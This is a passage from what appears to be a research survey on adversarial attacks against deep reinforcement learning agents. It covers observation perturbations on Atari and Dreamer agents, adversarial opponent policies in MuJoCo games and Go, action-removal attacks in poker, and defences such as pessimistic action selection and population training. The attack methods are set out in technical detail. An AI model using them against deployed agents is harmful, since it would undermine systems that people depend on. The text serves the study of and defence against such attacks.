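from the current state and action. If the agent could normally earn 10, and only 2 under the worst attack, an α of 0.6 requires that at least 6.8 remain within reach. The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Leaving aside a small correction term, the agent prefers a safer route when the gain in its worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in its normal return. At 0.6, a detour that costs 2 in normal return is worth taking if it adds more than 3 in the worst case.

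These optimal returns are unknown for large tasks, so the method uses a learned estimate of what a slightly older copy of the policy would earn at each attack strength. It then tries to use the strongest attack that meets the requirement. In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained at one fixed strength did well only near that strength, while training at random strengths gave broader protection. Setting α to 0.6 gave higher returns than either approach at every attack strength tested, and kept more of the clean return. The experiments cover one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting.

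### Choosing actions for the worst possible state

All these defences try to make the network robust. Pessimistic Q-learning also changes how the agent uses the network's output. The agent keeps a set of all the states it could be in, given its past observations and actions. Each new observation rules out states too far from it, and after each action the agent replaces the remaining states with those that could follow. It then takes the action whose lowest value across the set is highest.

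For example, an agent might be in either of two squares. In the first, going left is worth 8 and going right is worth 6. In the second, going left leads to a bomb and is worth −10, while going right is worth 5. If the attacker shows the agent the first square, an ordinary agent goes left. The pessimistic agent compares the worst values of each action, −10 for left and 5 for right, and goes right.

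The original method uses the worst-case rule both to learn values and to choose actions, so its success does not show which use matters. Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two uses by fixing each learned value function and changing only the rule for choosing actions. On a five-by-five grid, they scored each agent by its worst result across 21 learned attackers and a condition with no attack. With the same pessimistically learned values, the worst-case rule beat the ordinary rule in 89.6 per cent of 500 training runs. Learning the values pessimistically brought a smaller gain.

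The agents on this grid still did very badly. They lost 1 point per step, and their average worst result was −744 with the worst-case rule and −976 without it. The rule also lowered scores when nobody was attacking. An ordinary agent then averaged 7.35, while an agent using the rule averaged −687 because it considered three or four possible squares and avoided any move that might end near the bomb. In about 70 per cent of these episodes, the agent using the rule wandered until it reached the limit of 1,000 steps.

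On a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift the observed position by only half a step, pessimism offered a much better trade-off between performance with and without an attack. The pessimistic agent averaged 3.67 without attack and 1.98 against an attacker tailored to it, while the ordinary agent fell from 4.08 to −20.75. The pessimistic agent kept track of its possible states using the true rules of the environment, which a robot outside a simulator would not have.

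The agent's memory also creates a new vulnerability. On the small grid, the pessimistic agent averaged −159 against attackers trained to beat it. When Venkatesh and colleagues trained new attackers that could also see the agent's set of possible states, the average fell to −435.

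## What inside the network has been blamed for this sensitivity

One proposed cause of a policy's sensitivity to small perturbations is large Bellman errors in tiny regions. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how they trained the network. Other researchers have studied which patterns a trained network responds to, how it stores them, and which of its parts an attack disrupts. Most of these experiments alter the input or the training, and very few alter anything inside a trained network.

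### Fine and broad patterns on the screen

A Fourier transform breaks any change to an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. High frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next, while low frequencies vary gradually across the screen. Korkmaz used this transform in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) to compare ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by the smoothing method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. For each agent, Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbation that changed its preferred action. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for the smoothed agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ordinary agents.

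All these perturbations changed each pixel by less than 1/255, the maximum change the smoothed agents were meant to withstand. They must therefore come from frames or trained agents that no valid certificate covered.

The comparison shows that the training method affects which perturbations work best, but not that frequency explains the sensitivity. A more direct test would restrict the attacker to one band of frequencies at a time and measure the score.

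Korkmaz also blackened one pixel at a time. If this led the agent to choose another action, the method recorded how much lower the network rated that action than the agent's original choice on the unaltered frame. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to several rows of the screen that its character can't reach. In BankHeist, it was sensitive to the fuel gauge, which matters because the agent loses a life when it runs out of fuel.

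To measure how widely the sensitivity was spread, Korkmaz divided the sum of the pixel values in this map by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels are equally sensitive and the rest are not sensitive at all, the result is √k. In Pong, the result was 49.8 for the ordinary agent, equivalent to about 2,480 equally sensitive pixels, and 1.95 for the smoothed agent, equivalent to about 4. The smoothed agents' sensitivity was also more concentrated in the other three games. Blackening a pixel is an intervention, but it usually changes the pixel by far more than 1/255, so the map may not show where a tiny perturbation would do the most harm.

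If smoothed agents are more sensitive to broad patterns, they should perform badly under a change in brightness, which is the broadest pattern possible. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes in brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, blurring, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two and changes of perspective. An attacker can make any of these changes without knowing anything about the agent.

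In one comparison, Korkmaz added a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. This made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. Adversarially trained agents also did worse than ordinary ones under a wide range of other changes. Korkmaz concluded that certified training can limit how well a policy generalises. The certificates did not cover these changes, since even a shift of 3.1 grey levels is about three times the budget. But that does not explain why adversarially trained agents did worse than ordinary ones.

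The results are less clear at the fixed settings that Korkmaz had first used on ordinary agents, where nearly every agent collapsed however it had been trained. Blurring in BankHeist was an exception. On a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to the game's minimum score, the smoothed agent lost 0.003 and the ordinary one lost 0.983. Blurring removes fine detail, so this result fits the frequency account. But an agent trained with RADIAL, which also relies on certified bounds, lost 0.985.

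### Predictive but fragile features

Some patterns in an image help a network predict the right answer even though a tiny change can destroy or reverse them. Ordinary training does not prevent a network from relying on these fragile features. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such features explain why small perturbations fool image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, recall an experiment from that work. Ilyas's team altered images to push a classifier towards a wrong label, then trained a network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The network still learned to classify unaltered images correctly, so the perturbations seem to have carried information useful for the real task.

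Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for such features in Atari policies. Korkmaz found a small perturbation that changed the agent's action in one randomly chosen frame, scaled it to a fixed length, and added it, unchanged, to every frame of another episode in the same game or a different one. As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same length.

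The table gives the loss in each game, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a score as low as that of an agent that always takes its worst action. Korkmaz used two attack methods, Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net, and the elastic-net method favours perturbations concentrated in fewer pixels.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
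| New one for every frame (elastic-net) | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| One from the same game (elastic-net) | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| One from another game (elastic-net) | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| One from another game (Carlini–Wagner) | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Random noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

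Using the same perturbation on every frame often did more harm than using a new one for each frame. In JamesBond, the fixed perturbation repeatedly pushed the agent towards the same action, so the agent didn't jump far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck. Korkmaz argues that if a perturbation direction pushes the policy towards one action in many different frames, it probably corresponds to a feature the policy uses as a cue for that action.

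Perturbations computed on ordinary agents also harmed smoothed ones. When both agents played the same game, the loss was 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, while random noise caused a loss of at most 0.061. The experiment limited the overall length of the perturbation, so single pixels may have changed by more than the 1/255 that smoothing is meant to protect against.

The noise control makes this good evidence that particular directions cause the failures. But transfer between games depends on the attack method. With the Carlini–Wagner method, perturbations from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

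The experiment also doesn't show that these directions helped the agents to play. A linear policy, for which Korkmaz proves a theorem, illustrates the gap. Suppose that the policy gives each action a the score ⟨w_a, s⟩, the sum of the pixels in frame s multiplied by that action's weights. Adding εw_b to the frame raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖². If the weights of different actions overlap little enough, every other score rises by less than αε‖w_b‖², for some α below 1. If b was never more than d behind the best action, it wins in every frame once

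ε > d / ((1 − α)‖w_b‖²)

Random changes of the same length mostly cancel out. A single direction can therefore push every frame towards the same action, whether or not that direction represents a fragile feature.

Korkmaz suggests that the attack transfers between games because they contain related fragile features, but a cue for climbing a building has no obvious use in Pong. The cause could also be something the networks share, such as convolutional layers or closely related training algorithms. Korkmaz found similar transfer among four variants of the same kind of network, but this does not settle which explanation is right. A better test would be to remove a suspected feature from the training frames, retrain the agent and repeat the attack.

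### Finding the unstable directions

A perturbation computed from one frame may reflect a peculiarity of that frame. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead combines information from all the frames in ten episodes. For each frame i, the method computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change most quickly lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. It then forms the matrix

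L = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the direction of length 1 that has the largest average squared overlap with the gradients. It has one entry for each entry of the agent's observation, so a researcher can display it as an image.

Suppose the screen has only two pixels and the gradients in three frames are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average is (0, 1/3), which points to the second pixel because the two large gradients cancel. The matrix L has 6 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), which correctly points to the first pixel.

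Korkmaz compares two sets of frames by taking the main unstable direction from one set and measuring its average squared overlap with the other set's gradients. Dividing this by the largest possible overlap gives a score from 0 to 1. In the two-pixel example, a direction of (0, 1) from another set of frames would score (1/3)/6, or about 0.06.

The directions from two sets of unaltered episodes played by the same policy had similarity scores of 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist and 0.77 in RoadRunner, but only 0.49 in Pong. Between unaltered frames and frames under a Carlini–Wagner attack, the scores were 0.95 in Freeway, 0.28 in BankHeist, 0.16 in RoadRunner and 0.04 in Pong. Blurring also changed the directions considerably. Because even two unaltered sets scored low in Pong, small differences in that game are weak evidence that altering the frames had an effect.

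In smoothed agents, the main unstable direction was concentrated in a few small areas of the screen, away from those that mattered for ordinary agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from frame to frame, which Korkmaz describes as sharper jumps in sensitivity. The plots use standardised gradients, so they show how unevenly sensitivity was spread over time, not whether its overall level rose or fell.

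The method locates instability but doesn't by itself identify the cause. Korkmaz suggests using it to redesign the training environment so that the policy learns to ignore the highlighted pattern. Attacking the retrained policy would show whether the pattern had caused the sensitivity or whether the policy had become sensitive to something else.

### More features than a layer has dimensions

Gorton and Lewis instead blame the way networks store features, whether or not the features themselves are fragile. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Storing more features than the layer has units is called superposition. It causes interference, in which each active feature makes any feature that overlaps with it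 appear slightly active too. If few features are active at once, the interference is small and the network can suppress it with a threshold.

An attacker can change many features at once so that their interference adds up. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, the network filters out values below 0.1, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.05. Changing the target feature alone has no effect, because 0.05 is below the threshold. Changing the other 50 as well adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, which brings the total to 0.30, above the threshold.

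Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence. One is the theoretical argument that superposition could explain many known facts about adversarial examples, such as why perturbations look like noise and why training against them lowers ordinary accuracy. It could also explain the experiment with wrong labels, if perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right. Because these facts were already known, explaining them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

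The second line comes from a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When features are rarely active, the network stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, changing how often the features were active, and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With an older attack designed for this toy network, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Changing how often features are active also changes the data used to measure robustness, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, not create it.

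For their third line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis reversed the experiment. Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks, and average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But robust networks often withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

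The last line comes from ResNet18, an image classifier. Superposition can't be measured directly there, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust classifiers more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real classifier and then measure its robustness, so they could test only one direction of cause and effect in ResNet18.

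In the same classifier, attacked images activated more of these learned features than clean ones. Under a strong multi-step attack, the average number of active features in the last group of layers rose from 126 to 351. An increase is expected if attacks work through interference, but this is only a correlation.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the simple version of this account. They measure the share p of a layer's total activation that belongs to each learned feature, and compute an effective number of features:

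F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give an F of 4. If one feature has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition.

Adversarial training did not always lower the effective number of features. In image classifiers, the number could rise as robustness improved if the task was easy and the network had plenty of capacity, but it fell if the task was hard or the network was small. A network can therefore become more robust without reducing superposition, at least by this measure.

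In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack together. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, which stood in for fragile features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

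The design makes this result less surprising. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, which the strong features largely determine. At the highest sparsity level, the budget was a little under 1, nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The network may have dropped the weak features simply because the attack could overwhelm them, and fragile features in real images need not be so weak.

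None of these three papers tests the superposition account on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also relies on toy models and public datasets. A first step would be to apply Bereska and colleagues' measure to ordinary and smoothed Atari agents. This would show only a correlation unless someone also found a way to change the amount of superposition without changing the game or the network's skill.

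### Attacks aimed at the parts of a world model

Agents in the Dreamer family have several distinct parts, so a failure might be traced to one of them. At each step, an encoder compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers. A recurrent model keeps a latent state, the agent's internal summary of its situation, with a deterministic part h that carries memory and a random part z that represents uncertainty. The model first predicts z from the previous state and action, then corrects the prediction using the encoded image. A network called the actor uses h and z to choose an action, and another called the critic uses them to estimate the future return.

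Dreamer agents learn to act largely from imagined sequences of future latent states, which the recurrent model generates without new images. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents on ten simulated tasks from MetaWorld, where a robot arm manipulates objects, and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. They computed each perturbation from the network's gradients, with five objectives. The table shows the average performance (maximum 1) of one agent, R2-Dreamer, across a range of budgets. The last column counts how often each objective did the most damage among the 80 combinations of agent and task.

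| Target | What the perturbation tries to do | MetaWorld | Control Suite | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | Nothing in particular | 0.873 | 0.819 | – |
| Policy | Change the distribution of actions | 0.587 | 0.351 | 12 |
| Policy entropy | Make actions more random | 0.468 | 0.381 | 28 |
| Value | Lower the critic's estimate | 0.497 | 0.350 | 32 |
| Latent state | Move h and z away from their clean values | 0.597 | 0.391 | 4 |
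| Dynamics | Widen the gap between predicted and corrected z | 0.651 | 0.421 | 4 |

Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that robustness tests should cover the whole pipeline, since attacks on value estimates or latent states can be as harmful as attacks on the policy. This is sound advice on choosing attacks, but it is weaker as a diagnosis of which component causes the sensitivity, because every attack works by perturbing the input image. A perturbation designed to lower the critic's estimate must first change the encoder's output and then the latent state, which the actor also uses.

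The value attack was the most damaging objective in 32 of 80 cases, even though the critic has no part in choosing actions during the test. Overwriting the critic's output with an arbitrary number would not change the agent's behaviour, so the damage must reach the actor through the latent state. Perhaps the encoder represents images that lower the estimated value much like situations in which the agent is about to fail, and the actor responds accordingly.

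Locating the failure would require intervening inside the network. A researcher could run clean and attacked copies of the same episode side by side and replace one part of the attacked agent's latent state with its clean counterpart at each step. If replacing h recovered the agent's performance and replacing z did not, corruption of h, the agent's memory, would be the likelier cause. ARB4WM computes clean latent states for one of its attacks, but its experiments change only the image.

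It is similarly unclear why attacks early in an episode do more harm than later ones. On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 under the value attack when every frame was attacked, 0.678 when only the first half of the episode was, and 0.737 when only the second half was. Zhang, Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that errors persist in the agent's memory. But an early attack may also leave the robot in a bad position, such as lying on the ground, from which even an agent with a perfect memory would need time to recover. Restoring only the robot's position or only the agent's memory halfway through the episode would separate the two explanations.

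The four agents differ mainly in how they learn their internal representations. R2-Dreamer, whose training penalises redundancy between features, was the most robust on average in both sets of tasks. Dreamer-Pro, which groups images around learned prototypes, was the least robust and coped worst with random noise. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that less redundant features make a perturbation less likely to spread, and that small changes can push an image across the boundary between two prototypes. They did not measure either mechanism. Redundancy also differs from superposition, the packing of features together, so R2-Dreamer's advantage does not show whether superposition makes a control policy fragile.

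## Simulated robots beaten by opponents that do not play the game

Perturbing a camera image requires access to the victim's input, which a rival robot or another driver does not normally have. But if the victim observes its opponent, the opponent can change that observation by moving. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such movement is enough to make a well-trained policy fail.

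### The games and the attack

The experiments used games between two robots in the MuJoCo simulator. Each policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner fails. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round ring, and a player wins by staying up after the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

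Another team had trained the victims for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps by self-play, in which policies improve by playing against copies or earlier versions of one another. When one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play resembles adversarial training, so one might expect the resulting policies to be hard to exploit.

Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy against each fixed victim. The transition function of the adversary's environment includes the victim's moves:

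T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

where a_α is the adversary's action and a_ν the victim's. The adversary never sees the victim's weights. It received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training took 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's own training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

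In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of episodes, while the normal opponent won 47 per cent. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversaries in Kick and Defend did not stand up either.

In Sumo Humans, an adversary that falls loses at once, so the adversaries learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over 88 per cent of the time while trying to tackle its opponent. Against the other two victims, the adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of the time, less often than the best normal opponents did.

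An opponent lying on the ground is unfamiliar to a policy trained against runners and blockers, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behaviour would beat it. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but as many as 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, so unfamiliarity may explain more of the result there.

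### Hiding the adversary from the victim

An opponent's body can obstruct or trip the runner, or it can change what the runner observes and so lead it to choose bad actions. Videos of the adversary suggest that the effect comes through the runner's observations, but they can't rule out a subtler physical effect.

To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observation with fixed values, taken from a typical position at the start of an episode. In causal notation this is do(O = o₀), where O is the observed position of the opponent. The opponent's body stayed in the simulation and could still get in the way. The adversary and the victim's weights were the same as before. The results in You Shall Not Pass were:

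| Victim | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent's position masked | 78% | 1% |

Masking made the victim worse against the normal opponent, as expected of a runner that can't see the blocker, so it did not improve the victim's running in general. Against the adversary, however, masking took the victim from almost always losing to almost always winning. If the adversary had been winning by physical obstruction, masking should have left its win rate high, or raised it as it did the normal opponent's. The attack must therefore work almost entirely through the victim's observation of the adversary's position. The other games showed a similar but less clear trend.

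The test shows that the victim's observations of the adversary are necessary for the attack, but not which joint positions matter or how the network uses them. A test of sufficiency would feed the victim recorded positions of the adversary while the real adversary stood well out of the way. If the victim still fell, the observations alone would be enough to cause the failure.

The result is also evidence against the idea that more information always helps. An ideal decision-maker can't do worse by receiving extra information, because it can ignore it. This victim could have won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary by ignoring its opponent, but it had never learned when to do so. The policies also can't be ranked in a single order of strength, because the masked victim does better than the unmasked one against the adversary but worse against the normal opponent.

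### Unusual activations

Gleave and colleagues next recorded 128 activations from the victim's network at each timestep. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions to the activations that occurred against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate the likelihood of those that occurred against other opponents. Activations against the adversary were the least likely. In a two-dimensional plot for Kick and Defend, they also formed a separate, more scattered group.

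This fits the explanation that the adversary pushes the network into states it rarely reached in training. But the random opponent produced activations that were nearly as unlikely, and it almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those against the random one. So unusual activations alone don't make the victim lose. They may also be partly a result of losing, because the network receives the positions of the victim's own joints, and a falling robot has unusual joint positions. Unlike the masking test, this analysis changed nothing in the network, so it can't show whether unusual activations contribute to defeat or result from it.

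Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, found that an attack can also succeed while departing much less from normal play. At each step, their opponent follows the adversary's policy with probability ε and its original policy otherwise. In RoboSumo, another simulated wrestling game, they compared two attacks chosen to have equal win rates, one with ε at 0.2 and one with full control. The partial attack still shifted the victim's observations, but much less. They did not measure the shift in the victim's activations.

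### The size of the observation

Gleave and colleagues also proposed that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The adversary's joint positions make up 24 of these numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a humanoid, whatever its policy observes, so the comparison can't show that controlling fewer numbers caused the lower win rate.

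Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer by changing the number of observed values within one game. In Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The standard attack failed in the ordinary game. Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send the other meaningless tokens from a fixed set. The tokens affected neither the movements nor the rewards, so a perfect policy would ignore them. The attack succeeded when the set had 50 or more tokens and failed when it had fewer than 25.

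This is much better evidence than the comparison of humanoids and ants, because the bodies and the rules of movement stayed the same. But larger channels also made training slower and less stable, so the victims may have been easier to beat partly because they had learned the game less well.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious fix is to train the victim further against the adversary that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to around 10. A victim trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal opponent. Training against one of the two, chosen at random, worked better, but the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

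Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained victims. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original victim, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining seems to have stopped adversaries from winning by manipulating what the victim observes, at least against this attack, but not from winning through physical contact. If so, hiding the new adversaries from the victim should no longer protect it.

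### Training against many opponents

A broader explanation is that self-play exposes a policy to too few kinds of opponent. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) documents an extreme case in a competitive painting game. Between episodes 8,000 and 12,000 of self-play, an agent's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5 to 21.6 per cent. Its win rate against its training partner, the usual measure of progress, stayed near 50 per cent and so did not reveal the decline. Gleave and colleagues' victims could beat a range of normal opponents, so they were not this narrow.

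Czempin and Gleave tested the explanation by training a policy against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then trained new adversaries against the finished policy. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two agents try to hit each other with a light beam, adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million timesteps to beat a self-play victim that had trained for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against a victim trained with 80 opponents. With enough training, they beat these victims too, on average.

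When the victim in Simple Push with the token channel trained against two opponents, an adversary trained for the same length of time performed no better than an ordinary opponent, and one trained for twice as long gained only a small advantage. Training the victim against more than two opponents brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the game has only a few broad strategies.

Each opponent trained for as many timesteps as the victim, so the defence takes n + 1 times as much training as the victim alone. It delays an attacker more than it prevents the attack, and Czempin and Gleave tried it only in these two simple games. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *X-Box*, have since used a population method to train boxing policies for humanoid robots. The policies won 97.6 per cent of simulated bouts against an earlier method. That result measures strength against existing opponents, and an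 adversary trained against one of the finished boxers could still find a weakness.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues instead made the attacker learn much faster than the victim. When both learn at the same rate, their policies can cycle without settling. A faster attacker stays close to the strongest attack on the current victim, so each update to the victim counters nearly the worst case. They proved that the victim's return under the strongest attack, averaged over training, approaches the best possible value in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy. The proof covers policies stored as a table of action probabilities. In RoboSumo, where the policies are neural networks, they trained new attackers against the finished victims. These attackers did worse against the victim trained with a faster attacker than against victims trained by self-play or at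 equal speeds.

### Later attacks on trained policies

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applied the method to Go, and later work strengthened the attack in the original robot games. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise the adversary's reward function, then trained the adversary to concentrate on moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most. Compared with an attack rewarded only for winning, this raised the success rate from 51 to 85 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, from 68 to 91 in Kick and Defend and from 37 to 65 in Sumo Humans. The 51 per cent baseline in You Shall Not Pass was well below the 86 per cent that Gleave and colleagues had reported for that game, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

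An attacker may not need to take part in the contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that belong to neither side, rewarding them for damage to the victims and delays to their task. The bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios. We cannot tell from these figures whether the bystanders confused the victims or simply got in their way.

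In cooperative games, a designer learns little from the plain attack, because a partner can always ruin the task by refusing to cooperate. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. In their small example, the adversary has an action that gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. The requirement excludes that action, so the victim can learn to choose between its own two actions with equal probability, which guarantees it an average of 0.5.

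### Taking actions away

An attacker who controls the platform on which an agent runs could disable some of its actions, much as a fault might disable a robot's motor. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied this in small games, mostly simplified forms of poker. Before each of the victim's choices, an adversary deleted one of the legal actions, having learned which to delete in each situation. In the largest game, where the victim could face 5,531 situations, a DQN agent lost 0.09 per hand without interference, 0.63 when actions were deleted at random, and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to delete.

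Which situations an attack affects matters, as well as how many. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, Kujur matched random removal of actions to the learned attack, so that each affected the same number of situations, about 65. The victim lost 1.03 per hand under random removal and 2.32 under the learned attack. In a grid game where the victim flees a predator, always removing "up" did no harm because the victim took another route. Removing the most useful action at each position lowered the victim's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

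Kujur's proposed cause is the loss of meaningful choices, measured by

CAC_w = Σ_h ρ(h) · 1[|M(h)| > 1]

Here ρ(h) is the probability of reaching situation h, M(h) is the set of actions left there, and the last factor is 1 if at least two remain and 0 otherwise. If a victim reaches three situations with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.1, removing all choice in the first lowers the total from 1.6 to 0.6. In three-card Kuhn poker, this measure correlated at 0.77 with the victim's reward. Weighting each situation by how much the choice is worth raised the correlation to 0.81. Kujur also attacked the situations that ranked highest on the weighted measure, and the victim lost 0.29 per hand, compared with 0.19 under random removal. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this direct test supports the explanation only weakly.

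More training made matters worse. A normally trained Leduc agent lost 0.58 per hand when the attack began only after training, but 2.65 after it had continued to train under attack. In self-play the opponent is learning too, and it can learn to exploit the missing actions. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) tests this in Kuhn poker by removing the first player's ability to bet or call, so that it must always check and then fold:

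| Condition | First player's average reward |
|---|---|
| No actions removed, before the change | −0.041 |
| All choice removed, opponent keeps learning | −0.926 |
| All choice removed, population of five policies | −0.418 |
| All choice removed, fixed expert opponent | −0.228 |
| All choice removed, both players stop learning | −0.141 |
| One call-or-fold decision kept, opponent keeps learning | −0.065 |

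The same restriction does far more harm when the opponent can adapt to it. Using a population of policies reduced the loss, but a larger population did not reduce it further, and the first player lost 0.275 with three policies and 0.598 with fifteen.

A player with no choices left has only one possible policy, so training cannot make it more robust. Its opponent can bet every time and collect the stake of 1. The loss was 0.926 rather than 1 because the opponent still made some moves at random. Even in Leduc, where some choices remained, an agent retrained from scratch under the final pattern of removals lost 2.71 per hand. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the altered game rather than from a flaw in the original policy. A fairer measure of robustness to action removal would be regret, the gap between the victim's return and that of the best policy still available to it.

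## Superhuman Go programs and the cyclic attack

The simulated runners and wrestlers played well below human standard, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tried the same kind of attack on KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player. The paper found two ways to beat it. That paper and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several suspected causes of its weaknesses by changing the program or its training and attacking it again.

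### Go and tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules in these experiments, players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point that only their stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

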